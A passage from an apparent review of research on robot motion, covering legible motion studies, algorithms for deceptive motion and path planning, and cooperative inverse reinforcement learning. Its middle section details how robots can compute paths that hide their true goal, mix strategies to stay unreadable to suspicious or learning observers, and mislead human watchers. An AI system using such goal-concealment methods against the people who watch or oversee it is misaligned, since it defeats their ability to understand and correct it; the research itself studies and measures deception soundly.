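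To measure legibility, they asked some of these people to stop the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. The legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two types of movement was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large, but the type of movement accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores. There was little reason to expect a larger difference for HERB, since the model's legibility ratings for its two paths were close, at 0.67 and 0.63.

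The advantage was weakest for the human arm. People who watched it usually guessed right but took longer to commit to a guess. Dragan and Srinivasa suggested that observers have firm expectations about how humans move and lose confidence when a person departs from them even slightly.

Other participants judged predictability. They knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The predictable movements scored 0.8 higher on average, but the difference came from the dot and the human arm. HERB's predictable path matched people's expectations no better than its legible one. Some people had drawn a straight reach for HERB, and others something closer to the legible curve.

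To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and got five different answers. One thought HERB would have to reach from the right because its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another also expected it to reach from the right, but because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought HERB would move one joint at a time, a fourth that it would grasp the bottle from above, and a fifth that it would push against the other object for support. Some of these people expected a detour for reasons unrelated to communication. The cost function C, which favoured a direct reach, did not describe what they considered efficient for this robot.

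### How much exaggeration helps

A second experiment used only the dot, which most people did expect to move in a straight line. Dragan and Srinivasa compared the predictable path with six legible ones, with cost caps that doubled from 10 to 320. Each participant watched one path in slow motion and stopped the video when they recognised the goal. There were 297 usable responses.

Legibility rose with the cap up to 40 and then stopped rising. Scores did not drop significantly at the highest caps, although the researchers had expected them to. Every path with a cap of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the predictable one, and this time the choice of path accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in scores.

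The way legibility was first measured may have hidden a drop at the largest caps. With those caps, most people stopped the video near the beginning, and others waited until the end. Anyone who stopped at the first wide swing never saw the strange detour that followed. In a follow-up, 90 people therefore watched the whole first half of a movement before naming the goal and rating their confidence. They did best with the cap of 40, and worse with both the predictable path and the cap of 320. Those who saw the most extreme path also believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal, which is the doubt the cap is meant to prevent.

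### Making tea with a robot

In 2015, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, had 18 people act on their guesses while working beside a robot, which is harder than watching a video. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant worked out which cup it was reaching for and gathered the matching tea ingredients. Each round had four orders. In the third, the robot could be reaching for either of two cups that stood close together and far from its hand, so a direct reach was ambiguous.

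Every participant worked with predictable, legible and functional motion, in varying order. "Functional" was the researchers' term for motion from a standard planning program that searches for any path without collisions. They generated several functional paths and used the least legible, so this condition shows how badly such a program can do rather than how it does on average.

On the ambiguous order, participants identified the cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The time to finish the order did not differ significantly (p = .27), although 15 people finished sooner. In recordings, some participants guessed early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check, losing part of the time they had gained. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage, as the model predicts.

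Twelve participants preferred the legible motion. Their ratings of fluency, trust and the robot's abilities also tended to favour it over predictable motion, but these differences were not statistically significant. Both did much better than functional motion, which some people thought was the robot searching among the cups or deliberately tricking them. The planning program had no model of an observer and could not have intended either.

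Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, meaning closer to what they would have expected, even though it was less direct by design and they had already seen the predictable, direct motion in the practice round. Ratings of legibility and predictability were strongly correlated, at .91. Some people described the legible reach as "natural" or "direct", and some wrongly remembered the predictable one as starting towards the other cup.

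Dragan and colleagues called this rationalisation, meaning that after a movement had helped people coordinate with the robot, they came to believe they had expected it. To test this explanation, they ran a follow-up without the need to coordinate. Sixteen people online thought about how the robot would reach, watched both motions and chose the one that better matched their expectation. About 70 per cent of the choices went to the predictable motion (p = .0251). That p-value corresponds to 22 choices out of 32, so each person probably chose twice. The result fits the explanation, but the group was small, and the follow-up also used videos instead of a live robot and a direct choice instead of separate ratings.

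### When a straight reach is clearer

In all of these experiments, observers had to tell two objects apart. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths* (2016), Zhao, Shome and colleagues put 15 cups in front of a Baxter robot, which could reach ten of them with every type of movement tested. Thirty people sat facing the robot and, in 150 trials each, turned a pointer towards the cup they thought it was reaching for. The researchers measured how long the pointer took to settle on the right cup.

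People recognised the target fastest when the robot's hand travelled in a straight line and pointed at the cup throughout. An exaggerated curve with a pointing hand came second. People were slowest with the movement that changed the robot's joint angles least, which often carried the hand past the cup and back. They got better at reading that movement with practice, but never read it as quickly as the straight reach.

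Zhao and colleagues suggested that the curve did less well because the table was crowded, and swinging away from one cup brought the hand closer to another. The legibility score also favours a straight reach in that case. Their curves imitated exaggerated motion but did not come from a program that maximised the score for those ten targets, so the result counts more against exaggeration as a general rule than against the model. The direction of the hand is a harder problem for the model. People took longer to read the same straight path when the hand pointed at the table instead of the cup, but a model that tracks only the hand's position would rate the two movements equally.

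In the conference paper *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) studied which signals people themselves use to show what they are reaching for. They had 14 people reach for one of two bottles, either while the experimenter worked at a laptop or while he watched and they tried to show him their goal through movement alone. When he watched, participants took longer (750 milliseconds on average, compared with 650) and opened their hands widest earlier in the movement. They also often changed their grip, for example by taking a bottle from above. They exaggerated their paths little, and mainly when one bottle partly blocked the other. In a pilot, two people who already knew the research had made the kind of wide swing that Dragan and Srinivasa's program produces.

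The researchers then gave a simulated robot every combination of these four cues. Thirty people watched 96 videos each and guessed the target as early as they could. The score is the fraction of the video watched before a correct guess, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower is better.

| Cues in the robot's motion | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggerated path | 0.629 |
| Changed grip | 0.515 |
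| Exaggerated path and changed grip | 0.493 |
| Changed grip, longer duration, early hand opening | 0.458 |
| All four | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made guesses worse, but it did no harm alongside a changed grip, and the best combination included it. The figures for longer duration need some caution, because a slower movement gives people more time to decide within the same fraction of the video. Kebüde and colleagues also warned that their viewers had a single viewpoint with poor depth perception and that the hand always swung sideways. Earlier, in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2016), Bodden, Rakita and colleagues compared several ways of producing expressive motion and found that the methods' relative merits depended on the arm's design and the measure of success.

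Wallkotter and colleagues tested their ten legibility scores by asking people to guess a robot's target from part of its movement. For videos of a real arm, which 640 people watched, most scores correlated with the share of correct guesses at about 0.5 in absolute value. This may overstate how well the scores work, because the clips included early and late stages of the same movements, and any score that changes as the hand nears its target will correlate with the guesses to some extent. In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles, and the angle changed how often they guessed right. Dragan's score ranked the straighter movement as more legible, but people guessed better with the other. The test used only two movements, so this is a single wrong ranking, but most of the scores shared the underlying fault of ignoring where the observer stood.

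### Where the robot is going, or which way it will pass

A robot can also signal information that people don't need. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) sent a wheeled robot up and down a two-metre-wide corridor while 45 people walked the other way. One version signalled which end of the corridor it was heading for, although this was already fairly obvious. Others signalled which side they would pass on, which was either fixed at random for each encounter or adapted to the person's movement. Another version added no signal.

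The version that signalled its destination was rated least competent, at 4.62 on a nine-point scale, and people sped up and slowed down most around it. The two that adapted their passing side scored 5.66 and 5.75. These ratings may partly reflect courtesy, since a robot that moves to the side the person is not using also gets out of the way, and one participant praised it for "giving me space". Goyal and colleagues also asked whether people could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going, and the answers did not differ significantly between versions. In a second experiment with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently favour it.

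### Showing a person what the robot believes

In shared autonomy, a person with a motor impairment might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the arm infers their goal from the input and helps. The person, in turn, tries to tell from the arm's movement whether it has inferred the right goal. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help does not show which one the arm has inferred as the goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used legible motion to convey the robot's belief about the person's goal.

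Their program does not plan a whole path, because the person may change direction at any moment. Many times a second, it scores each possible small movement a by

L(a) = log P(a | g\*) − log max P(a | g),

where g\* is the goal the robot considers most likely and the maximum runs over all the other goals. P(a | g) is the probability that a noisily rational person who wanted g would make that movement. A high L means that the movement would make sense for g\* and much less sense for its closest rival. The program then picks the movement with the highest value of wL minus the remaining distance to g\*, where w sets the importance of legibility. It considers only directions within a cone around the direct one, which limits detours much as Dragan and Srinivasa's cap does.

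The arm's movement blends the person's command with the robot's choice. As the robot grows more confident and gets nearer to the goal, the person's share falls from 60 per cent towards 20 per cent. If the person lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

Twenty people tried a version on a screen, where two goals were close together and far from the start. The program paused halfway through each trial, and participants said whether the robot had understood them and which goal it had inferred. In separate trials, they rated intuitiveness and collaboration from 1 to 10.

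| Weight on legibility, w | Thought the robot had understood | Named the inferred goal correctly | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

Without legibility, people named the goal barely more often than chance. Most of the improvement came with the middle legibility setting, and some participants found the strongest one too assertive. A weakness of the questions is that participants knew their own goal, so anyone who trusted the robot would have named the right one whenever the robot had inferred it correctly.

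Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.08 to 8.25 and for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. Average joystick effort fell by 27 per cent, which suggests that people noticed when they could leave the work to the robot. Reaching the box took 12 per cent longer (11.13 seconds, up from 9.91), so total effort per reach fell by about 18 per cent. For safety, the researchers did not stop the arm halfway to ask what people had understood.

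Liu and colleagues had hoped that legible motion would also expose the robot's mistakes sooner, but they did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They acknowledge that the person could then find the error harder to ignore, because the robot moves more assertively and has more control. They also did not test scenes with many objects, where Zhao's participants had found a straight reach clearer.

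### Whose expectations?

The model does best where its assumptions about the observer are most likely to hold. People expected the dot to move in a straight line and knew its two possible goals, and a moderate detour helped them infer the goal, as predicted. With HERB, the designers' cost function did not match what people expected. In other experiments, observers used cues the model left out, such as the direction of the hand, or needed to know something other than the destination.

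Defenders of the model can often reasonably attribute each of these failures to a poor choice of cost function or goals, but a model is hard to refute if its inputs can change after every failure. A stronger test, which none of these experiments ran, would record what each person expects of a particular robot, derive the cost function from those expectations, and predict which movement that person will read fastest. Researchers would have to ask before the person works with the robot, because the tea experiment suggests that people who have found a movement helpful will later say they expected it.

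## Motion that hides the goal (2014 to 2022)

A robot that can calculate which goal a person will infer from its movement can also use that calculation to mislead them. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa developed this idea in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), having first presented it in 2014. A person still watches the robot reach, but is now an adversary, for example an opponent who scores by getting to the object first. The researchers had sport, games and military uses in mind. They also suggested that a robot able to measure deception could avoid misleading people by accident.

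### Reversing the legibility score

A legible path makes the probability of the true goal, G*, high from early on. For a deceptive path, the program does the opposite:

minimise ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) dt

among paths that end at G*. The probability comes from the same formula as before and rests on the same assumptions, that the observer knows the possible goals and expects the robot to move efficiently.

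In the two-object example, the hand starts at (0, 0), its target is at (3, 4) and the other object is at (−3, 4). A first step right to (1, 0) raises the probability of the true goal to 0.77. A step left to (−1, 0) leaves the hand 5.66 units from the true goal and 4.47 from the other object, so the probability falls, by symmetry, to 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. A step straight up to (0, 1) keeps the hand equally far from both objects, and the probability stays at 0.5.

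Dragan and colleagues modelled three strategies for hiding a robot's goal. An exaggerating robot picks a decoy and moves so that an observer would give it the highest possible probability, which with only two goals is the same as making the true goal's probability as low as possible. A switching robot alternates between goals on a fixed schedule, which in their version means signalling the decoy during the first and third quarters of the movement and the true goal during the other two. An ambiguous robot keeps the two probabilities as close as possible for as long as possible. On this model, exaggeration should deceive best, because an observer who sees an ambiguous path will still guess right about half the time, whereas a decoy makes the observer confidently wrong.

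### What people drew, and what fooled them

The strategies came from six volunteers and a professional animator, whom the researchers asked to draw deceptive paths for a simple, faceless robot character in eleven scenes. The volunteers exaggerated towards a decoy in 67 per cent of cases, switched in 14 per cent and stayed ambiguous in about 5 per cent. In another 7 per cent, they drew a direct path to the decoy and then continued to the true goal. Many of the exaggerated paths circled the decoy first. These percentages come from very few people, who changed strategy from scene to scene mainly to try something new.

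A second study compared a volunteer's hovering path, the animator's path and the program's exaggerated path with a direct reach. Each of 234 people watched part of one path and guessed the goal. All three deceptive paths misled more people than the direct one. The program's path revealed the goal earliest of the three, because it curved smoothly and so began its turn early. Near the end, 65 per cent of its viewers guessed right. The hovering path fooled people for longest. The program could not have produced it, because its model does not represent loitering near an object.

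The third study compared the three strategies and had 313 usable responses. Exaggeration misled people most, followed by ambiguity and then switching, and all the differences were statistically significant. Ambiguity misled people more than the model predicted. Many viewers were sure that the robot was heading for one of the objects when it was moving straight up the middle.

The program also worked for a real arm with seven joints. Among 120 people who watched videos of the arm, far more guessed its goal wrong when it took the deceptive path than when it reached directly. Some kept their wrong guess even after the arm had begun to turn back, saying the robot was finding a better angle for its hand. When six other people had to deceive with their own arms, three exaggerated their motion in much the same way. One instead reached straight for the decoy, reasoning that in a game an exaggerated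 reach would make the opponent suspicious.

### Whether people notice, and what it costs in trust

In the sixth study, 12 people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles the robot would take and grab it first. The robot reached predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, seven people thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, three assumed the arm had to move that way, and two thought a programmer had drawn the movement by hand.

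Participants rated the robot as a better adversary after the deceptive round and trusted it less. Both changes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a rise in how engaging they found the robot did not. One man who believed the deception was intentional trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules. Others accepted that it had played fair but said they now knew it could trick them. Trust seemed to fall further among those who thought the deception was intentional, but this is weak evidence because the groups had only seven and five people. The study also had no group that played a third round without deception, so part of the change may come from losing a round. The effect of repeated deception on trust is also unknown. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a later study of playful deception by a robot handing things over, gave each participant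 only one deceptive handover.

### Deceiving the same person again

If there are only two goals and a robot always exaggerates its movement towards the decoy, an observer who notices this pattern can infer the true goal as reliably as from a legible movement. Dragan and colleagues described repeated encounters as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In each round, the robot's movement points either to the true goal or to the decoy, and the observer either trusts the movement or assumes the opposite. The observer gains 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one.

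| | Robot signals the true goal | Robot signals the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Observer trusts the signal | Observer +1, robot −1 | Observer −1, robot +1 |
| Observer distrusts the signal | Observer −1, robot +1 | Observer +1, robot −1 |

Suppose the robot lies with probability p, and the observer gains 1 for being right and loses 1 for being wrong. An observer who always trusts the robot averages 1 − 2p a round, and one who always distrusts it averages 2p − 1. If the robot lies 80 per cent of the time, the observer does best by distrusting it and gains an average of 0.6 a round. If it lies 20 per cent of the time, trusting it gains the same. Both averages are zero only when p = ½, which leaves the observer nothing to exploit. The robot cannot guarantee itself a better average than zero, because an observer who trusts it at random half the time can prevent that.

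The last of the seven studies tested this on people. The 51 usable participants completed six rounds, each in a different scene. In each round, they watched the robot's movement up to its midpoint, named the goal, and then watched the rest, which showed them whether they had been right. One group saw only exaggerated paths and another only ambiguous ones. The third group saw a deceptive movement in the first round, when nobody expected it, and then a mix of deceptive and legible movements.

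In the first round, the decoy deceived everyone, while the ambiguous path deceived about 40 per cent of people. By the sixth, people had adapted to the decoy, and it did significantly worse than the ambiguous path. Over all six rounds, the ambiguous path deceived people about half the time, and the mixed strategy did significantly better than either of the others.

That lead for mixing is larger than the theory guarantees. The calculation shows only that the robot will do no worse than a coin toss. The robot in the mixed group happened to lie in four of the six rounds, and its observers mostly kept believing its signals. The researchers expected the advantage to disappear in a longer game, as people learned to discount the signals.

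### The last point at which the observer can be misled

The same question arises for whole journeys. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy taking an important person to one of five destinations while an enemy waits to learn which one before sending an assassin. The convoy is the actor, and the paper models the observer as a program that compares the route so far with the optimal route to each destination.

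Masters and Sardina call a point on the path truthful if the true goal is more probable there than every other goal, and deceptive otherwise, so a tie counts as deceptive. The last deceptive point is the one after which every point is truthful. They measure success by how much closer to its goal the actor has come by that point, rather than by how many steps it has taken, because a convoy could circle a decoy all day and still have a long way to travel with its true goal apparent.

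Under their model, as under Dragan and Srinivasa's, the distance already travelled cancels out and the probabilities depend only on where the actor is now. A designer can therefore draw a map of every place where the true goal is the most probable one, and ask how near to the goal the actor can come without entering that area. Let a be the distance from the start to the true goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. At a point on the route between them, r from the true goal and c − r from the decoy, the goals are equally probable when the actor has made equal progress towards both:

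r − a = (c − r) − b, and therefore r = (c + a − b) / 2.

No path can deceive this observer within a distance r of the true goal. With several decoys, the smallest r applies. If the decoy lies directly beyond the true goal, b equals a + c and r is zero, so the actor can travel the whole way without revealing its goal. If the decoy lies on the way to the true goal, r equals c and the deception ends at the decoy.

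In the two-object example, a and b are 5 and c is 6, so r is 3 and the last deceptive point can be no later than (0, 4), midway between the objects. A hand that goes straight up to this point and then across travels 7 units, while one that touches the decoy first and then comes back travels 11. Both paths deceive the program up to (0, 4). Masters and Sardina point out that a person would identify the true goal earlier than the program on the longer path, because a hand that reaches the decoy and doesn't stop there has obviously come for something else. They would know the true goal with 6 units still to go.

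Masters and Sardina tested their strategies on 50 problems using maps from computer games, with three extra goals placed at random. The table gives the share of paths that were deceptive at two stages before the actor came within r of its goal.

| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive just before r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| To the decoy, then to the goal | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
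| To the best last deceptive point, then to the goal | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, avoiding all truthful points | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Full deception therefore required a path only about 15 per cent longer than the shortest one, compared with 74 per cent longer for going to the decoy first. Finding the shorter deceptive path took about 700 times as long as running the version that did not avoid truthful points, but most of that time went into calculating the map of probabilities, which a planner could do once in advance. The only observer was the program, so the figures don't show whether these paths would deceive people.

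### Journeys with uncertain outcomes

A vehicle on a real road network can choose its turns but not how long each stretch will take. *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) extended deceptive planning to Markov decision processes, where the program must find a policy instead of a single path.

Each state has a penalty. For exaggeration, the penalty is 1 plus the true goal's probability minus that of the most probable decoy, which in the two-object example is 0.47 at (−1, 0) and 1.53 at (1, 0). For ambiguity, it is the sum of the differences between the goals' probabilities. The program looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty among those that maximize the actor's chance of reaching its goal. Its unknowns are the expected number of times the actor takes each action in each state. The expected total penalty is a weighted sum of these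 numbers, so the search is a linear program and finds a global optimum, whereas gradient methods can stop at a local one. A second linear program then picks the quickest of the equally deceptive policies.

How far the actor must go out of its way depends on how efficient the observer expects it to be. If the observer expects near-perfect efficiency, a slight departure from the shortest routes to the true goal is enough to suggest the decoy. If the observer allows for some waste, the actor has to go closer to the decoy to suggest it. If the observer expects almost random movement, every path fits every goal equally well, so nothing the actor does can mislead and the program returns the shortest path.

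Savas and colleagues ran two online studies comparing exaggerated paths from their method with paths from earlier methods. In the first, 320 people saw part of a path through a grid with obstacles and two goals, and guessed which goal it led to. They guessed wrong about ten times as often with the new method as with the shortest path, and twice as often as with Dragan's gradient method. Masters and Sardina's simplest strategy, which goes to the decoy first, also misled people significantly more often than those two. In the second study, with 240 people and four goals, that strategy failed because it headed for the decoy nearest the true goal, so its path was the same as the shortest one. The new method's lead over the gradient method was not significant for people's first guesses, and showed only when they also named a second choice.

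These comparisons did not include Masters and Sardina's strategy of avoiding truthful points, which might have done better. They also used grids where every move succeeded, so the part of the method that deals with uncertainty has not been tested on human observers. Savas and colleagues illustrate that part with a calculation using real traffic speeds in Manhattan. When the vehicle needed at least an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 30 minutes, it took a shortest route. When the limit was 40 minutes, it headed for the decoy first.

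### An observer who expects a trick

All of these planners assume that the observer does not suspect deception. Masters and Sardina call their observer naive and defend the assumption only for first encounters. The assumption persists in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), which models the adversary as a passive observer who expects optimal paths. The six-round study suggests that a constant decoy fails once people know about it, and later work has asked what the actor can still achieve when the observer is suspicious from the start.

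An observer can lower its confidence when the actor's behaviour looks wasteful for every possible goal. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, built this into the formula for goal probabilities. For each goal, they divide the cost of the best route from the start by the cost of the best route that includes the actor's actions so far. They then replace β with the largest of these ratios, raised to a power. In one example, where an actor zigzagged between three goals, the gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely goals was 0.07, compared with 0.58 under an older formula. Low enough confidence could also serve as a warning of possible deception.

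With the power set at 2, as in their examples, a hand that moves straight up to (0, 4) would reduce β from 1 to 0.51, and one that moves sideways to (−1, 0) would reduce it to 0.83. But a hand that moves straight towards the decoy leaves β at 1, because its path so far is perfectly efficient for reaching the decoy. This formula would not have detected the deception by the volunteer who avoided exaggeration so as not to arouse suspicion. To detect a plain feint, the observer has to consider what a deceiver would do, and the actor then has to allow for that.

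Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, worked out where this reasoning settles by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. Their observer defends two sites and must permanently commit one unit of resources to one of them in each unit of time. The actor wants as few resources as possible at its true goal when it arrives. At equilibrium, the observer knows the actor's strategy, including how often it feints, but not its goal.

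The two-object example shows how much deception still helps against such an observer when both goals are equally likely at the outset. The actor's best plan is to go straight up for 2.27 units and then turn towards its goal, 3.46 units away. The observer has to guess until the actor turns, so on average it places half of the first 2.27 units correctly, and it places all the rest correctly. The total is 4.60 units, compared with 5 if the observer had known the goal all along. Carrying on to (0, 4), Masters and Sardina's last deceptive point, would bring the total back to 5 because the longer journey gives the observer more time. If the actor were known always to touch the decoy first, the observer would place 11 units correctly.

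When one goal is more likely than the other, the actor has to randomise as well. In one grid, the goals had probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. An actor with the less likely goal always took a route that kept both goals possible for a while. An actor with the more likely goal took that route two thirds of the time and otherwise took a shortest path. Two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so an observer who saw the shared route had no reason to favour either goal.

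Rostobaya and colleagues then tested the older strategies against the equilibrium observer on 200 random maps for each obstacle density. Ambiguous paths did better than exaggerated ones, whereas the exaggerated paths had done better with Dragan's unsuspecting viewers. Both did worse than the equilibrium strategy. From some starting positions, the actor could do no better than go directly to its goal. The analysis covers only two goals and assumes that each side reasons perfectly, but within those limits ambiguity and mixing still help somewhat against an observer who expects them.

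Real observers are more likely to learn from experience than to calculate an equilibrium. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated an observer that did so. It was a neural network that guessed the goal from roughly the first half of each journey, then learned the true answer and retrained, repeating this 400 times. Planners with a fixed style of deception, even ambiguity, did well at first but lost their effect as the network came to recognise their paths. A planner that kept changing its routes, and learned how the observer was changing, stayed harder to read. However, it received the observer's prediction after every journey, which few real adversaries would supply. A simulated pirate that used the predictions to chase the planners caught every kind more often as the observer gained experience, but caught the adaptive planner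 least often.

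## Teaching a goal to a cooperative observer (2016 to 2026)

A robot that knows what a person wants can help them get it, so the person has a reason to make their goal easy to infer. Here the person is usually the actor, and the robot is a cooperative observer.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the actor behaves as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such behaviour can teach a robot poorly. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't show a watching robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long, as a better teacher would. They add that the robot should not adopt the person's reward function as its own. If it learns that people want coffee in the morning, it should bring them some without wanting any itself.

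### A game with one reward function

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game for two players, a person and a robot. It works like a Markov decision process, except that each player has a separate set of actions and the next state depends on both choices. The reward for each step is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ is a list of numbers that fixes what the person wants. Both players receive this same reward. At the start, chance draws θ from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees the result. After that, both see the state and each other's actions.

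The rules contain no bonus for teaching or learning, so the person gains by teaching only because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them. Some earlier models also had a robot help a person whose goal it did not know, but they treated the person as part of the environment, so the person could not choose to teach. Researchers now call the wider family of these games assistance games. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the cooperative game as the base case of that family.

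Finding the best pair of policies can be extremely hard when two cooperating players both have private information, because each may have to allow for everything the other could have seen. This game is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used that fact to turn the game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees everything both players see but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The person takes the action listed for the true θ, and the coordinator uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about θ.

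The result is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a single agent makes decisions without seeing the whole state. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of ordinary states times the number of possible values of θ. The coordinator has the same information about θ as the robot, so an optimal robot can choose its actions from the current state and its current belief about θ, without using the earlier history.

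The remaining difficulty is the number of rules. With 5 actions and 10 values of θ, the coordinator has 5¹⁰ rules to choose from at each step, or nearly 10 million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person knows both the state and θ, so a program can work out the person's best action for each θ separately. Their method also allows for people who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems that the method could solve, the person's best policy included teaching, and the robot did better when it interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

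All of this describes the best two players could do if they had agreed on their policies before the game began. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real person and robot have no such agreement.

### A detour that pays for itself

Suppose a robot knows that it may drive on the pavement but not whether it may cross the grass. This situation comes from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), but the numbers are illustrative. The robot watches a person walk to a gate, which is 5 steps away by the pavement and 6 by the grass. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and crossing the grass adds a penalty of 20 if it is forbidden. The robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and it assumes the person is noisily rational with β = 1.

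In fact the grass is allowed. If the person takes the efficient pavement route, which costs 5, the robot's belief that grass is allowed falls slightly, to 42 per cent. Later the robot has to make a trip of 12 steps by pavement or 4 across the grass. At 42 per cent, the risk of the penalty is too high, so it takes the pavement, and the two journeys cost 5 + 12 = 17 in total. If the person instead takes the grass route, which costs 6, the robot's belief rises to almost 100 per cent, because hardly anyone would go that way if it cost 26 and the pavement cost 5. The robot then crosses the grass on its own trip, and the total is 6 + 4 = 10.

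Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if the robot were absent may not be a person's best response, even when the robot expects exactly that behaviour. Their proof uses an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

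Someone acting alone would make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. The table shows what happens if θ is 0.49 and the robot assumes that the person is acting alone. Ramachandran and Amir's result implies that the robot does best by acting on its average estimate of θ.

| Person makes | Reward | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Reward | Total |
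|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn but gains 4.10 on the robot's. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while a mixture is worth 51 for any θ. The person should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If the robot learns that people do this, its estimate of θ becomes 0.22 after two staples and 0.78 after two paperclips, but it still makes the same things. Neither player can then gain by changing only their own strategy.

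Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from efficient demonstrations. A robot that assumes every demonstration is the best possible performance will wrongly model the users who most want to help it.

### The grid experiment

To test this in a larger setting, they simulated a person who steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then started again from a random square and acted alone. The reward in each square depended on the square's distance from several centres. Both players knew where the centres were, but only the person knew how good or bad each one was. The robot inferred this with Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method.

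One simulated person simply collected as much reward as possible. The other gave an instructive demonstration, choosing the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward of the path τ, whose feature counts are φ(τ). The second penalizes the distance between those counts and φ_θ, the average counts the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. η sets how much reward the person will give up to teach. In one example, the efficient path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that spot's location. The instructive path visited both high-reward areas.

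The researchers tried 500 random reward functions with 3 features and with 10. They measured the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward. They also measured how far the estimated rewards were from the true ones, and how much the resulting behaviour differed. Instructive demonstrations did significantly better on all three measures, and their lead on the last two was larger with 3 features.

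A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A robot that assumes the person acts randomly learns nothing from their behaviour. If it assumes they act perfectly, and several reward functions share the same optimal path, the person has no way to signal which one is right.

No people took part, so the experiment measured how much teaching could help this robot, not whether people teach in this way.

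### Doing a task and showing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) studied that second question in *Showing versus Doing*. In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a small grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. For the other group, a partner who did not know the goal would see their moves, and the bonus depended on how well the partner did afterwards.

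One goal was up and to the right of the start, and a second was directly below the first. Someone who goes right and then up seems for most of the way to be heading for the lower goal, while going up first rules that goal out. On the trials where the researchers' model of teaching favoured one approach over another, people demonstrating the task chose the more informative approach an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task. The demonstrators also swerved more often on the way to the lower goal, which the model had not predicted.

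The second experiment concerned rewards that carry over to new grids. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points per step, giving eight possible reward functions. All 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group also knew that a partner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would count towards their own bonus.

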